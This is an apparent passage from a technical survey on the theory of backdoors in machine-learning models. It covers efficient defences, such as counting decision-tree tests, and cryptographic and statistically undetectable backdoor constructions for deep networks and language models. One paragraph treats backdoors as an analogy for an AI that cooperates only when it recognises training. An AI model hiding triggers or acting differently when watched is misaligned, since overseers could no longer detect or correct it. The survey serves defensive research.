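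The learning method in that proof takes exponential time. The defender can use an efficient method instead if one exists that reliably learns every function in the class from random examples, whatever their distribution. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, meaning that a fast defence succeeds against any sufficiently rare backdoor.

The reverse does not hold, because defending can be easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues show this for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. Without training a copy, the defender counts the tests the tree applies to the suspicious input and flags the input if there are too many. Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible endpoints, inputs are uniformly random, and the backdoor changes at most one input in $2^{40}$. To single out so few inputs, the original and backdoored trees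 must together apply at least 40 tests to the trigger. The original tree applies 20 or more tests to a random input less than 0.1% of the time, so the backdoored tree nearly always applies more than 20 to the trigger.

Some classes of hard-to-learn functions are easy to defend, but if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defence works for the class of all programs of moderate size. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its key. They change one answer and then obfuscate the program, rewriting it so that nobody can work out how it was built. Even given the whole program and the triggered input, an efficient defender does little better than chance.

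The main restriction is that the trigger is drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. If the attacker could choose it, or see it before choosing the original function, they could make the honest and backdoored cases look alike. Because the trigger is a typical input, a copy that is accurate on typical inputs will probably answer it correctly. A stop sign with a yellow square is not typical of the defender's photographs, so the theorem does not guarantee the right answer for it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead let the attacker choose the input but not the true function.

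Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that learns to cooperate only when it recognises that it is in training. In that case, nobody draws the trigger at random. The researchers consider defences based on learning unsatisfying because a similar learning process would have produced the problem. They hope for more defences that, like the one for decision trees, examine how the model reached its answer.

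### How far trained networks are from these assumptions

No theorem described here shows that a deep network trained on a few thousand clean inputs will be free of an arbitrary backdoor. MEDIC's generalisation bound applies to neural networks, but only on clean inputs.

Self-correction depends on a rule that connects the right answer at one input to the right answers at others, and nobody knows such a rule for photographs. Adding a picture of a stop sign to one of a speed-limit sign doesn't give a picture whose label is the sum of the two labels. Uniformly random inputs are also a poor fit, because a uniformly random image is static, and a classifier's accuracy on photographs is little evidence of how it will label static. The accuracy requirements are out of reach as well. The CIFAR-10 networks in earlier sections were wrong on around one image in ten, and the Fourier theorem can require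 fewer than one error in millions.

The guarantee for the learning-based defence is hard to apply to large networks, because their VC dimension usually grows at least as fast as the number of weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. With a VC dimension of 10 million, the constants in the proof would give a guarantee better than a coin toss only if the backdoor changed fewer than about one input in 300 million. A trigger might be that rare, but each copy would then need around 60 million examples. The bound is probably pessimistic, since networks often learn from much less data than their VC dimension suggests, but it gives no assurance to someone with 2,500 images.

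The first attack theorems had similar limits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 white-box constructions cover only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, and that their designers did not test them on any real architecture. Later researchers used obfuscation to cover arbitrary networks, but obfuscation remains impractical.

Recent extensions seem to have strengthened attacks more than defences. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports a backdoor construction for both convolutional networks and transformers. It also describes an earlier backdoor for language models that no efficient tester can set off, even with access to the weights, though a tester might still notice that the model contains something unusual.

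*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger kind of concealment for deep networks. If the network is large enough, even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored weights from honest ones. The backdoor is a secret pattern that the attacker can add to any input while leaving the network's output almost unchanged.

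The theorem requires a first layer that compresses the input with fixed random weights, and later layers that never shrink or stretch differences too much. These conditions exclude many ordinary classifiers, because they reduce their features to a few class scores. Bogdanov and colleagues built an example network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of features. Its first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the theorem's limit on a tester's advantage scales as $\sqrt{256/784}$, or about 0.57, so it offers little assurance of concealment at this size. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure to future work.

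Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only corrupt training labels cannot plant a trigger rule that is infeasible to learn. If training on labelled examples installs the rule in the model, the same training is a way to learn the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and untriggered inputs could repeat the training and recover the rule.

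Kaneko tested this on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, with two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the key was a single secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

The proof is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not removing the backdoor. It assumes the defender has labelled triggered inputs, which someone training a surrogate on clean inputs does not have. It also excludes attackers who use a secret key to tailor the poisoned inputs themselves. Within those limits, a cryptographic backdoor has to come from someone with more control than a label poisoner, such as a supplier who sets the weights or the random numbers used in training.
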